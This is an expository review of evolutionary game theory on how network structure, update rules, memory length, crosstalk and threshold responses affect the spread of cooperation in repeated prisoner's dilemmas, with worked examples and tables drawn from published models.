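*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) replaces k with a number that can be calculated exactly for any network, still under death-birth updating and weak selection. Sun and colleagues call this number the network coefficient, τ. Selection favours cooperation if τ is positive and b/c > τ.

The method traces each agent's strategy back in time. The agent copied it from a neighbour, who had copied it from another, so the path back is a random walk through the network. Two agents have the same strategy if their walks meet at a time after the first cooperator appeared. The expected time until the walks meet therefore measures how long the two agents spend with different strategies.

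Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for pairs at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. A cooperator's rival is two steps away and escapes the cost c for a time t₂. In return, the cooperator has a cooperating neighbour for longer than its rival does, by t₃ − t₁. The cooperator comes out ahead if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, which gives

τ = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the three times when everyone has k neighbours: t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. So τ = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which is well above k in small populations and approaches k as the population grows. With four neighbours each, τ is 7 for the 16 agents on a four-by-four wrapped grid and 4.3 for 100 agents.

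Even when selection favours cooperation, the advantage may be small. Suppose 100 agents have four neighbours each, b = 5 and c = 1, and each unit of average payoff per link changes an agent's chance of being copied by 1%. A lone cooperator then takes over with probability 1.09%, compared with 1% by chance. Allen and colleagues found τ accurate in simulations where cooperating lowered an agent's fitness by up to 2.5%. Unless P = NP, there is no efficient general method for determining whether cooperation is favoured under selection of arbitrary strength.

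Unequal links can lower τ. Suppose each agent in a large population has one strong link and three ordinary ones, and interacts and copies ten times as often along the strong link. The formula Allen and colleagues derive gives a τ of about 1.6, compared with 4 when all four links are equal. As the strong link gets stronger, τ approaches 1, and any cooperation that produces a net benefit can spread. Allen and colleagues conclude that cooperation does best where agents have strong pairwise ties.

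Small changes to a network can also determine whether it ever favours cooperation. A star, with one central agent linked to all the others, never does, because a random walk on it alternates between the centre and the outer agents, which makes t₃ equal to t₁. Linking the centres of two large stars brings τ down to 5/2. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies these random walks to games that change over time.

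### What hubs do

Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation does much better on scale-free networks than on regular ones. Their result depends on hubs, the few agents with very many links. Cimini and Sánchez explain that hubs usually earn more in total because they play more games. Hubs rarely copy their neighbours, who often copy them.

This helps cooperating hubs more than defecting ones. If b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 21 of whom cooperate, earns 63 − 50 = 13. If each neighbour has four links, none can earn more than 12, so the neighbours copy the hub, and its payoff climbs towards 100. Neighbours also copy a defecting hub, but each cooperator who does so lowers the hub's payoff by 3. Eventually the hub earns so little that it may copy a cooperator.

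The advantage largely disappears if we divide each agent's payoff by its number of links. The hub with 21 cooperating neighbours then scores 13/50, or 0.26. A defector with four links scores 0.75 even if the hub is the only cooperator it meets, so it has no reason to copy the hub.

Allen and colleagues average payoffs in this way. They calculated τ for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, including scale-free ones, and every positive value was above the network's average degree. For many of these networks, the average degree of an agent's neighbour was a better guide to τ. Hubs raise that number because they are neighbours of so many agents. Even with averaged payoffs, some unusual structures have a τ below their average degree. If many large stars have all their centres linked to one another, τ falls to 3/2, although the average degree is 2.

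Whether hubs help therefore depends on how agents compare their neighbours. Agents would tend to copy hubs if they compared total wealth, but not if they compared the payoff per relationship.

### When agents ignore their neighbours' payoffs

Cimini and Sánchez compared seven update rules on the same networks. Most of their simulations used 1,000 agents with ten neighbours on average, arranged in a grid, a random network or a scale-free network. They also tested an email network, a network of users of an encryption program, and a control in which the links changed after every round. Each agent started with a random probability of cooperating and, under most of the rules, revised it every ten rounds. The table gives the results for payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 3.

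| Rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation; Fermi rule with little noise | Yes | Mostly full defection, with a little cooperation around hubs |
| Death-birth (the agent may keep its own strategy); unconditional imitation | Yes | Cooperation on all fixed networks, but not when links change every round |
| Voter model: copy a random neighbour | No | Cooperation stays near its starting level, on average |
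| Best response: move towards whatever would have paid more last round | No | Full defection on every network |
| Reinforcement learning from one's own payoffs | No | 30–40% cooperation on every network, if the aspiration level lies between P and R |

Some cooperation survived under the second pair of rules even though b/c = 3 was far below the average degree of ten. This doesn't contradict the condition b/c > k, which concerns a lone cooperator under weak selection. Here agents cooperated half the time at the start, and payoffs strongly influenced whom they copied.

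Cimini and Sánchez suggest that the absence of network reciprocity under the three payoff-blind rules may explain why the network made no difference in some experiments. But a rule can remove the network's effect without producing defection, and only best response led to full defection. Three rules are also a small sample for a general conclusion, and none of them has an agent return a neighbour's cooperation or defection.

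### Where defection wins

When agents do copy success, too many links can rule out cooperation. If every agent has k neighbours, τ is no longer positive once k reaches half the population, and no benefit is then large enough for selection to favour cooperation. In a fully connected population of N agents, τ is −(N − 1). A negative τ means that selection can favour spite, in which agents harm others at a loss to themselves. Allen and colleagues examined 1.3 million random networks and found that cooperation was impossible on 29% of them, a share that rose with the average number of neighbours.

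Even with fewer links, cooperation fails if b/c is too low, and the threshold depends on the update rule. In a large population with k = 4, a ratio of 5 is enough under death-birth updating, but Ohtsuki and colleagues' imitation rule requires 6. Under birth-death updating, no ratio is enough.

Frequent random switching also hinders cooperation, because it scatters defectors through the clusters that protect cooperators. Allen and colleagues extended their condition to agents who, with probability u, pick a strategy at random instead of copying one. Selection then favours cooperation if cooperators make up more than half the population in the long run, with well-connected agents counting for more. On a very large tree where every agent has four neighbours, the condition gives the following thresholds.

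| Share of revisions made at random (u) | Required b/c |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 10.1 |

As u approaches 1, the required ratio grows without limit. Cooperators' neighbours are then hardly more likely to cooperate than defectors' neighbours, so a cooperator gives up kc and gets almost nothing in return.

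## Reciprocal strategies on networks and the value of memory

An agent that always cooperates loses to a defecting neighbour in every round. A tit-for-tat player loses once and then stops cooperating with that neighbour, so it loses much less at the edge of a cluster. To study reciprocity and clustering together, theorists still have agents slowly copy successful neighbours, but let them copy whole rules for playing a repeated game.

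### Tit-for-tat against always defect

Ohtsuki and Nowak place tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors on large networks where everyone has k neighbours and plays a separate repeated game with each of them. Over a whole game, two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player loses c and the defector gains b. Two defectors earn nothing.

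In a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors always starts at a disadvantage because it loses c to everyone it meets. Tit-for-tat may still spread by chance until it is common enough to earn more than defection. Under weak selection, a lone tit-for-tat player takes over with a probability above 1/N if tit-for-tat would earn more than defection when a third of the population used it. That requires (b − c)/(1 − δ) > b + 2c, or b/c > 4 when δ = 0.5.

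On a network, clustering has the same effect as adding an amount H to a tit-for-tat player's payoff against a defector and subtracting H from the defector's payoff. Under death-birth updating,

H = [(k + 1)(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (b + c)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

With k = 4, δ = 0.5 and c = 1, two tit-for-tat players each earn 2(b − 1), and H is (9b − 11)/10. The condition becomes 2(b − 1) + 3H > b + 2, which holds if b is above 1.97. Repetition alone or the network alone would require a b/c ratio of 4.

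The table gives the b/c that a lone tit-for-tat player needs in order to do better than chance.

| δ | Well-mixed | Death-birth, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 10 | Pairwise comparison, k = 3 | Pairwise comparison, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.25 | 25.55 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.25 | 3.73 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

Under pairwise comparison, no b/c ratio would be enough to sustain cooperation in a one-shot game, so cooperation here depends almost entirely on repetition. H is now [(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (b + c)]/(k − 2), which is positive only if b/c > (2 − δ)/δ. This is the earlier condition δ > 2c/(b + c) rearranged, so under pairwise comparison a network helps whichever strategy is safer for an agent unsure of its partner. The network can therefore hurt cooperation. At δ = 0.5 and b/c = 2.25, tit-for-tat players can resist a few defectors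 in a well-mixed population but not on a network with k = 3, where they need a ratio of 2.5.

On networks, tit-for-tat can also have the advantage over defectors at every frequency, even when it is very rare, which never happens in a well-mixed population. With k = 3 and δ = 0.5, this requires a ratio of 1.86 under death-birth updating and 4 under pairwise comparison. These formulas assume weak selection. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997) had already studied the same two strategies on lattices without that assumption in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, and they also found that tit-for-tat could invade a population of defectors.

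Many partners are harder to keep track of than a few. Ohtsuki and Nowak represent this with an error rate of k/(2(k + κ)), where κ is the number of neighbours at which a player gets one move in four wrong. If κ = 10, the error rate is 12% with three neighbours, 25% with ten and 45% with a hundred. In an infinitely repeated game under death-birth updating, the b/c required for tit-for-tat rises from 1.29 with three neighbours to 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred. So even when relationships never end, tit-for-tat does well only if each agent has few partners.

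### What happens when other rules can appear

Comparing only two strategies leaves out others that might undermine the winner. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) allowed any strategy that a machine with a finite number of internal states can carry out. In well-mixed populations, cooperation and defection kept replacing each other, and defection was substantially more common.

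The cause was a two-step process that García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call indirect invasion. If nobody makes mistakes, an agent who always cooperates earns exactly as much among tit-for-tat players as they do. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance, and defectors, who could not have invaded the original population, can then exploit them. García and van Veelen report that such invasions account for more than 80% of the transitions in these cycles in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

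A small amount of assortment led to high levels of cooperation, sustained by conditional strategies. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose players of a rare strategy meet one another with probability r and otherwise meet defectors, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each when they meet, and each loses 1 against a defector, so tit-for-tat can invade if 20r > 1 − r, or r > 0.048. Unconditional cooperators lose 10 against each defector and need r > 0.33. Clustering far too weak to support unconditional cooperation can therefore still bring reciprocators back after a collapse.

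Lattice simulations give similar results. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013), agents on a spatial network used rules with one round of memory. Cooperation took over even in strong prisoner's dilemmas, and the population reached the highest total payoff available.

### Small groups can undermine reciprocity

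Structure doesn't always help cooperation. Murase and colleagues divided 120 agents into groups. Agents played only within their own group but occasionally copied someone from another. Each agent used one of the 16 deterministic rules that depend only on the last round. They compared 60 groups of two with a single group of 120.

When b/c was 1.5, the pairs cooperated more than the single group. A tit-for-tat player paired with a defector earns almost the same as its partner in a very long game, so it has an even chance of converting that partner. Two tit-for-tat players then earn more than two defectors, and members of other groups copy them. Tit-for-tat took over a population of defectors with probability about 1/2 in pairs and 0.18 in the single group.

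When b/c was 3, the single group cooperated more, because win-stay, lose-shift was stable in it but not in pairs. The rule that displaced it defects unless both players defected in the previous round. With c = 1, this rule earns 5/3 per round against win-stay, lose-shift, which earns 1/3 against the rule and 2 against itself. In the large group, almost everyone plays win-stay, lose-shift, so a lone invader earns 5/3 while the others earn 2 from each other. In a pair, the invader has only its partner to outperform, and the partner earns 1/3. Other groups still tend to copy pairs that play win-stay, lose-shift, but that advantage outweighs the losses within pairs only if b/c is above 5. Once the invading rule has spread, unconditional defectors can replace it.

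Van Veelen and colleagues found only benefits from structure because their assortment parameter makes players of the same strategy meet more often. Dividing a population into groups also reduces the number of rivals each agent faces, and when rivals are few, an agent gains an advantage by doing better than its partner, even if this lowers its own payoff. When the benefit of cooperation was very high, both arrangements in Murase and colleagues' main model led to full cooperation.

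### A threshold for any set of rules

Sun and colleagues derive a condition that covers any network and any set of rules with a fixed memory length. Their basic case is the memory-1 strategy, which consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and four probabilities for later rounds, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD. The first letter is the player's own last action and the second is the partner's. The four probabilities are (1, 0, 1, 0) for tit-for-tat and (1, 0, 0, 1) for win-stay, lose-shift.

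If the partner's probabilities are q_CC and so on, the outcome of one round determines how likely each player is to cooperate in the next:

| Last round | Chance that the player cooperates | Chance that the partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC | q_CC |
| CD | p_CD | q_DC |
| DC | p_DC | q_CD |
| DD | p_DD | q_DD |

The second row contains q_DC because the partner sees the same round from the other side. If players carry out the wrong action with probability ε, each p becomes (1 − 2ε)p + ε, and each q changes in the same way.

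The players choose independently, so each row determines the probabilities of all four outcomes in the next round. If the two entries in a row are x and y, both players cooperate with probability xy, only the player does with probability x(1 − y), only the partner does with probability (1 − x)y, and neither does with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). These probabilities make up the transition matrix M, which has one row for each outcome of the last round.

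Let v list the long-run shares of the four outcomes. In an infinitely long game with errors, v is the only set of shares that satisfies vM = v. In a game that may end, v = (1 − δ)v₀(I − δM)⁻¹, where v₀ gives the probability of each outcome in the first round and I is the identity matrix. The player's payoff per round is then (b − c)v_CC − c·v_CD + b·v_DC. For example, win-stay, lose-shift against always defect alternates between CD and DD, so on average it loses c/2 per round while the defector gains b/2.

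Agents revise their strategies by death-birth updating under weak selection, and they very rarely try a random strategy. The population therefore nearly always uses a single strategy, and a new one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives. Long-run cooperation is the average rate at which strategies cooperate with themselves, weighted by how long the population uses each one. Without selection this average is one half. Sun and colleagues count cooperation as favoured if the average is higher, which for positive thresholds above 1 means

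b/c > (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

The network coefficient τ is the ratio that cooperation requires in the one-shot game when τ is positive. L depends on the available rules, the error rate and δ, but not on the network. In infinitely long games without errors, L is 5 for deterministic reactive-1 rules and 529/239, or about 2.21, for deterministic memory-1 rules.

| Network | τ | One-shot game | Reactive-1 rules | Memory-1 rules |
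|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, four neighbours each | 4 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| Four-by-four wrapped grid | 7 | 7 | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| Complete graph of 50 agents | −49 | No ratio is enough | 5.55 | 2.30 |

Repetition matters most on the complete graph, where everyone is linked to everyone else. Even there, cooperation remains difficult in very small groups. In a fully connected group of seven, reactive-1 rules need a ratio of 29, and in a group of six no ratio is enough.

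Sun and colleagues checked their thresholds in simulations of 50 agents with an average of 10 or 30 neighbours, on both regular and scale-free networks. The network makes much less difference once agents can reciprocate. On the regular networks, τ is 16 with 10 neighbours and −144 with 30, while the memory-1 thresholds are 2.0 and 2.2.

### What L measures

When τ is above 1, weak selection favours strategy i over strategy j if

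(τ + 1)(π_ii − π_jj) + (τ − 1)(π_ij − π_ji) > 0,

where π_ij is i's payoff per round against j. Payoffs between players of the same strategy count for more because neighbours often share a strategy. At τ = 4 the weights are 5 and 3.

Adding up this comparison over all pairs of strategies leaves one number that depends on the rules, e (for exploitation). It is the slope of a line relating how often each strategy cooperates with itself to how much more it gives other strategies, on average, than it gets back. L is then (1 + e)/(1 − e). In the one-shot game e = 1, so L is infinite and the threshold is τ. If strategies that cooperate with themselves gave no more to others than they received, e would be 0, L would be 1, and any b above c would be enough.

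There are eight deterministic reactive-1 rules, because each of four responses can begin with either cooperation or defection. Always cooperate gives more than it gets against half of the eight, and always defect gets more than it gives against half. Tit-for-tat cooperates fully with itself if it starts by cooperating and never if it starts by defecting, but it doesn't give more than it gets over a long game in either case. These two versions lower e from 1 to 2/3, which makes L equal to 5.

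The same calculation explains why any error rate above zero makes L infinite for deterministic reactive-1 rules, so that repetition no longer helps. After enough rounds, each version of tit-for-tat cooperates half the time against itself, whichever action it began with. This equals the average for the set, so tit-for-tat no longer affects the slope, and e returns to 1.

Other sets of rules lose their advantage more gradually. For memory-1 and reactive-1 rules that cooperate with intermediate probabilities, L rises steadily with the error rate. For deterministic memory-1 rules, L is positive when errors are rare but negative when they are frequent, so repetition then makes cooperation harder than in the one-shot game. Sun and colleagues describe reactive rules as more robust to errors. Among deterministic one-round rules, however, this means only that repetition has no effect with reactive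 rules but makes cooperation harder with memory-1 rules.

The simpler reactive-1 rules also have the lower L when few further rounds are likely, while memory-1 rules have the lower L when relationships last and errors are rare. Longer games generally reduce L, but for deterministic reactive-1 rules L is lowest near δ = 0.9.

### Does a longer memory help?

In infinitely repeated games without errors, L falls as agents remember more rounds, for both reactive-n and memory-n rules. The benefit shrinks or disappears when games are short, because agents have little history to use. Sun and colleagues present the benefit of longer memory as a challenge to a well-known argument by William Press and Freeman Dyson. The Max Planck Society's *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025) summarises that argument as showing that remembering more than an opponent brings no strategic advantage.

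Press and Dyson argue that, in a game between two players, remembering more than the last round gives you no advantage against an opponent who responds only to that round. For each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, a strategy with a longer memory has an average probability of cooperating next, taken over everything that might have happened before. A memory-1 rule that cooperates with those four probabilities produces the same long-run outcomes against this opponent, and therefore the same payoffs.

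But the equivalent memory-1 rule depends on the opponent. Consider an agent who defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. After a round in which the agent cooperated and the partner defected, the agent cooperates 91% of the time if the partner defects at random in 10% of rounds, but 67% of the time if the partner defects at random in half of them, so no single memory-1 rule matches both cases. In an evolving population, a strategy has to do well against many others, including copies of itself with equally long memory. Press and Dyson's result can therefore be correct for every pair with a short-memory opponent while longer memory still helps cooperation spread.

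A longer memory also makes "friendly rivals" possible. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, examine these strategies, which cooperate fully with copies of themselves despite occasional errors and never let an opponent earn more than they do. Win-stay, lose-shift has only the first property and tit-for-tat only the second. Friendly rivals need at least two rounds of memory, and they make up only about one in 8,000 deterministic memory-2 rules and one in 2.6 million memory-3 rules.

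Murase and Baek compared how strategies evolve when they can remember at most one round and when they can remember up to three. In well-mixed populations, the extra memory made no major difference, because a strategy could usually succeed by either cooperating well or avoiding being beaten. In populations divided into groups, a strategy needed to do both. It had to avoid being beaten to survive within its own group, and cooperate well to be copied by outsiders. Friendly rivals, which have both properties, became dominant with longer memory, and cooperation came close to its maximum even when its benefit was too low to support it in a well-mixed population. Longer memory thus removed the weakness that had let another rule displace win-stay, lose-shift in pairs.

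These results agree only partly with those of Sun and colleagues, whose formula implies that a lower L also helps on a complete graph. The difference is probably due to the strength of selection. When selection is weak, the population uses every strategy for almost the same amount of time, so L reflects the whole set, including many rules that no sensible agent would adopt. Under the strong selection in Murase and Baek's simulations, a few successful rules dominate, so adding millions of mediocre ones has little effect.

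How agents use the extra memory also matters. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society* reports that considering a partner's full sequence of actions is better than only counting how often the partner cooperated.

### How far the thresholds apply

Because selection is weak, long-run cooperation is only slightly more than 50% just above Sun and colleagues' threshold, so a low threshold for favouring cooperation doesn't imply a highly cooperative population. Selection strength may also explain a disagreement about randomness. Sun and colleagues find that deterministic rules generally support cooperation better than probabilistic ones. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) finds that under stronger selection, probabilistic memory-1 rules reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tested,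 while near-deterministic ones did not. With two rounds of memory, near-deterministic rules succeeded too.

The assumption that agents rarely explore may matter even more. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, put the usual threshold for one-round memory at b/c = 2. Win-stay, lose-shift also becomes an equilibrium at this ratio, since a defector earns b/2 per round against it and a cooperator earns b − c. But they found high levels of cooperation at ratios only slightly above 1 when agents explored randomly at intermediate rates.

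Nowak's simulations extend this to larger populations. With 1,000 or more agents and frequent exploration, cooperation remained high even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit. Exploration supplies the tit-for-tat-like rules that can break up a population of defectors. In large populations, it also maintains a mixture of reciprocal rules, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. With only 100 agents, periods of cooperation became shorter as exploration increased. The result also depends on new strategies often having response probabilities close to 0 or 1, and cooperation is much less successful if agents draw those probabilities uniformly.

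These populations were well-mixed. On networks of memoryless agents, random switching has the opposite effect and raises the required b/c. Sun and colleagues' thresholds apply only when exploration is rare, so they don't show which effect would be stronger among reciprocators on a network.

Nearly all of these models also assume link-by-link play, in which an agent applies its rule separately to each partner, so their thresholds may not hold under single-action play.

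## One response for all neighbours: how defection spreads

When each agent plays the same action against all its neighbours, defection can spread through the network. Equilibrium theorists use this spread as a deliberate threat, but a mistake can also start it. Whether it then dies out depends largely on how strongly each agent responds to its neighbours.

### One mistake on a ring

Suppose agents sit on a ring, so each has two neighbours, and each cooperates only if both neighbours cooperated in the previous round. Everyone cooperates until agent 1 defects by mistake. The table lists the agents who defect in each round.

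| Round | Ring of five | Ring of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 5 | Everyone | 1, 3, 5 |

On the ring of five, everyone defects from round 5 onwards, four rounds after the mistake. On the ring of six, half the agents defect in every round for ever, with odd- and even-numbered agents taking turns. If b = 3 and c = 1, each agent gains 6 in one round and loses 2 in the next, an average of 2 per round, compared with 4 under full cooperation.

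The rings differ because one has an odd number of agents. An agent defects t rounds after the mistake if it can be reached from agent 1 in exactly t steps, with doubling back allowed. On a ring of six, an even number of steps from agent 1 always ends at an odd-numbered agent. On a ring of five, a full lap takes an odd number of steps, so eventually every agent can be reached in every round. Other networks behave the same way. On a four-by-four wrapped grid, one mistake would leave half the agents defecting, but if diagonal neighbours also counted, everyone would end up defecting.

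If each agent instead cooperates when at least one neighbour did, the mistake disappears after one round, because both of agent 1's neighbours still have a cooperator on their other side. But nobody punishes an agent who defects on purpose. A permanent defector earns 6 per round and its two neighbours earn 1 each.

Link-by-link tit-for-tat confines the damage without this drawback. If agent 1 defects by mistake only against agent 2, those two take turns defecting against each other, but every other link stays cooperative. On the ring of six, the mistake lowers the group's total payoff by 2 per round out of a possible 24, compared with 12 under single-action play when agents required both neighbours to cooperate.

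Win-stay, lose-shift corrects mistakes between two players, but it doesn't reliably do so on a ring. Suppose each agent repeats its action if it earned at least 2 in total and switches if it earned less. On the ring of six, defection spreads until everyone defects in round 4. All six then earn nothing, switch together and return to full cooperation. On the ring of five, the agents never all defect in the same round, and the number of defectors alternates between four and three forever.

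### Thresholds and shortcuts

The first two rules on the ring are threshold rules, under which an agent cooperates if at least a fraction h of its neighbours cooperated in the previous round. If h is above 1/2, an agent with two neighbours cooperates only if both of them did. Spencer (2018), in *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, names the sociologist Duncan Watts as an earlier user of such rules.

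In the book *Small Worlds* (2003, first published in 1999), Watts studied a generalised tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift on small-world networks. To build such a network, we can link each agent on a ring to several of the nearest agents on either side, then move one end of a few links to agents chosen at random, which creates shortcuts. Newman's article, also titled *Small Worlds*, gives an example with 1,000 agents and ten neighbours each. Moving about one link in 64 cuts the average distance between two agents from 50 steps to 7.4.

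Moving so few links barely changes the clustering coefficient, the average share of pairs of an agent's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. Moving many links destroys most of this clustering. Masuda and Aihara (2024) report in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* that Watts found both strategies survived alongside defectors only if clustering was high enough, and died out above a critical share of moved links. Watts also related the average distance between agents to how long the population took to settle.

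Shortcuts therefore affect both the speed of change and its outcome. Masuda and Aihara found a similar pattern among memoryless agents who copied their best-earning neighbour. When the temptation to defect was moderate, populations with more shortcuts settled sooner but ended with fewer cooperators.

Whether defection can spread along a single shortcut depends on the agent's threshold. If an agent needs all its neighbours to cooperate, one defector at the far end of a shortcut is enough to make it defect. An agent that tolerates one defector keeps cooperating unless another neighbour defects too. With lower thresholds, defection spreads to an agent only if several of its neighbours defect.

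Spencer tested how large a shock cooperation can survive. He started with five separate groups of ten agents, each linked to everyone else in their group, and then moved links at random to join the groups. All agents started as cooperators except a randomly chosen share, who had to defect for six rounds. Spencer counted cooperation as collapsed if fewer than 15% of agents cooperated afterwards.

When the groups are separate and h = 0.8, an agent cooperates only if at least eight of its nine neighbours do. One forced defector in a group has no lasting effect, but two make the whole group defect permanently. Defection can't spread between separate groups, so a single surviving group keeps overall cooperation at 20%. Collapse therefore requires at least two forced defectors in each of the five groups. When the groups are linked, defection in one group can spread and make others collapse.

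In the simulations, more clustering let cooperation survive larger shocks, but only once the clustering coefficient reached about 0.35 with h = 0.6, or about 0.75 with h = 0.8. At the lowest thresholds, cooperation was so robust that the network made no difference. Spencer found the same general pattern on a real network of 1,421 Norwegian company directors, linked if they sat on the same board.

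The size of the shock matters as much as the network. In another set of simulations, 24 agents each had five neighbours and needed four of them to cooperate. A simulation counted as a collapse if at most 30% of agents were cooperating at the end.

| Agents who defect at the start | Chance of collapse in separate groups of six | Chance of collapse on a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 72% |
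| 45% | 90% | 99.5% |

When 45% of agents defect at the start, cooperation nearly always collapses, so an experimenter would have trouble detecting any effect of the network. Spencer offers this as one reason some experiments with people found no such effect.

### When one relationship affects another

Agents that can treat each neighbour separately may still do so imperfectly. After one partner defects, an agent may retaliate against the next partner or confuse the two. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, call this crosstalk. In their model, an agent plays a separate repeated game with each neighbour and remembers the response it plans for each. With probability γ, it gives its current partner the response it had planned for the previous one.

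If everyone else plays tit-for-tat, one unconditional defector eventually ends all cooperation, on any connected network and at any crosstalk rate above zero. The defector's partners sometimes pass its defections on to others, who return them. The defector keeps adding new defections, and tit-for-tat players never start cooperating again on their own.

Generous tit-for-tat can contain the damage. Reiter and colleagues placed a defector at the centre of a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1. When the other agents forgave a third of defections, only those next to the defector earned noticeably less.

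Forgiveness works better when agents have few neighbours. Among 16 agents, one of them a defector, the generous players earned more than the defector at crosstalk rates up to 0.85 on a ring, but only up to 0.41 on a complete graph. The previous partner is also the current partner half the time on a ring, compared with once in 15 games on a complete graph, so more confusions are harmless on a ring.

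Crosstalk makes agents punish innocent partners, but on the complete graph it does more damage by making them reward the defector with responses meant for someone else. According to the model's payoff equations, without crosstalk the defector earns an average of 1.00 per game and the generous players earn 1.84. At a crosstalk rate of 0.41, all of them earn about 1.73. The generous players lose only 0.11, while the defector gains 0.73 because its partners cooperate with it 58% of the time instead of 33%.

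Players therefore need enough forgiveness to keep defection from spreading from partner to partner, but not so much that defecting becomes profitable. As crosstalk becomes more common, the level of forgiveness that gives generous players their largest lead over a defector first rises and then falls. The highest level at which they can resist a defector falls as either the crosstalk rate or the number of neighbours increases.

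Reiter and colleagues also let strategies evolve, with b = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.5. Forgiving strategies became common on a ring and a grid but not on a complete graph. Cooperators could not cluster because agents could copy anyone in the population. The advantage of having few neighbours therefore came from how crosstalk affects reciprocity.

A variant of the model connects crosstalk to threshold rules. An agent computes a score that gives weight 1 − γ to the current partner's last action and weight γ to the average of all its partners' last actions, then compares the score with a threshold. At γ = 0 the agent responds to each partner separately, and at γ = 1 it responds only to the average. Cooperation again becomes harder to sustain as γ rises.

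These models fix γ in advance. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) instead let agents learn whether to link their behaviour in two simultaneous games. Agents with a different partner in each game cooperated less than agents who played only one game, even though they learned to link the games only slightly. In their experiment with 316 students, playing two games at once also reduced cooperation when both were with the same partner. The basic model had predicted an increase in that case, so something other than confusion between partners must also have reduced cooperation.

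### The steady state of the moody rule

Threshold rules are deterministic, but people in experiments respond less predictably. Researchers inferred moody conditional cooperation from data on people playing on networks, and it can be written as a probabilistic rule. Let x be the share of an agent's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. The agent cooperates with probability px + r if it cooperated in that round, and with probability q if it defected.

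To find the long-run level of cooperation, let y be the share of agents who cooperate. A mean-field calculation assumes that each agent's neighbourhood resembles the whole population, so that x equals y on average. The share who cooperate in the next round is then y(py + r) + (1 − y)q. In a steady state this equals y, which gives

py² − (1 + q − r)y + q = 0.

With p = 0.4, r = 0.4 and q = 0.25, the only solution between 0 and 1 is y = 0.35. If 60% of agents cooperate at first, the share of cooperators falls to 48%, 42% and 38% over the next three rounds. If nobody cooperates at first, it rises to 25%, 31% and 34%. So defection doesn't take over the population, but a high level of cooperation doesn't last.

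The number of neighbours, k, does not appear in the equation because its effects cancel. A single defection lowers the chance that a cooperating neighbour will cooperate again by p/k, and there are k such neighbours, so it causes about p further defections whatever the value of k. But on the ring where agents cooperated only if both neighbours had, one defection caused two more.

The same reasoning shows how much forgiveness full cooperation requires. Suppose agents always cooperate after a round in which they and all their neighbours cooperated, so that p + r = 1. After one mistaken defection, an average of p neighbours defect in the next round, and the agent that made the mistake defects again with probability 1 − q. The number of defections shrinks on average only if p + 1 − q is below 1, or q > p. Agents must therefore be more likely to resume cooperating after their own defection than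 to stop because of their neighbours' defections. If q is lower than p, cooperation settles at q/p, which is 63% for p = 0.4 and q = 0.25 and falls to zero when q is zero.

The mean-field calculation ignores assortment, the tendency of cooperators to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and the assortment is A, an average share y + (1 − y)A of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate. This adds py(1 − y)A to the share who cooperate in the next round. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, with the original values of p, r and q, A is between 0.02 and 0.03 by a rough calculation. The share who cooperate would then be less than half a percentage point higher than the equation predicts.

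### Simulations on very different networks

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, checked this in simulations of 10,000 agents. They mixed moody conditional cooperators with agents who ignored their neighbours, some cooperating 80% of the time and others 20%. They took the moody agents' probabilities of cooperating from an earlier experiment, in which people who had just defected were slightly less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

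Average cooperation was practically the same on a square grid, a random network and a scale-free network, and the mean-field equation predicted it accurately for every mix of agents. In one set of simulations, with somewhat different probabilities, cooperation started at 59% and soon fell to about a third on all the networks. The network slightly affected how cooperation approached its final level, but strongly affected only how payoffs varied between agents, since some had more cooperative neighbours than others.

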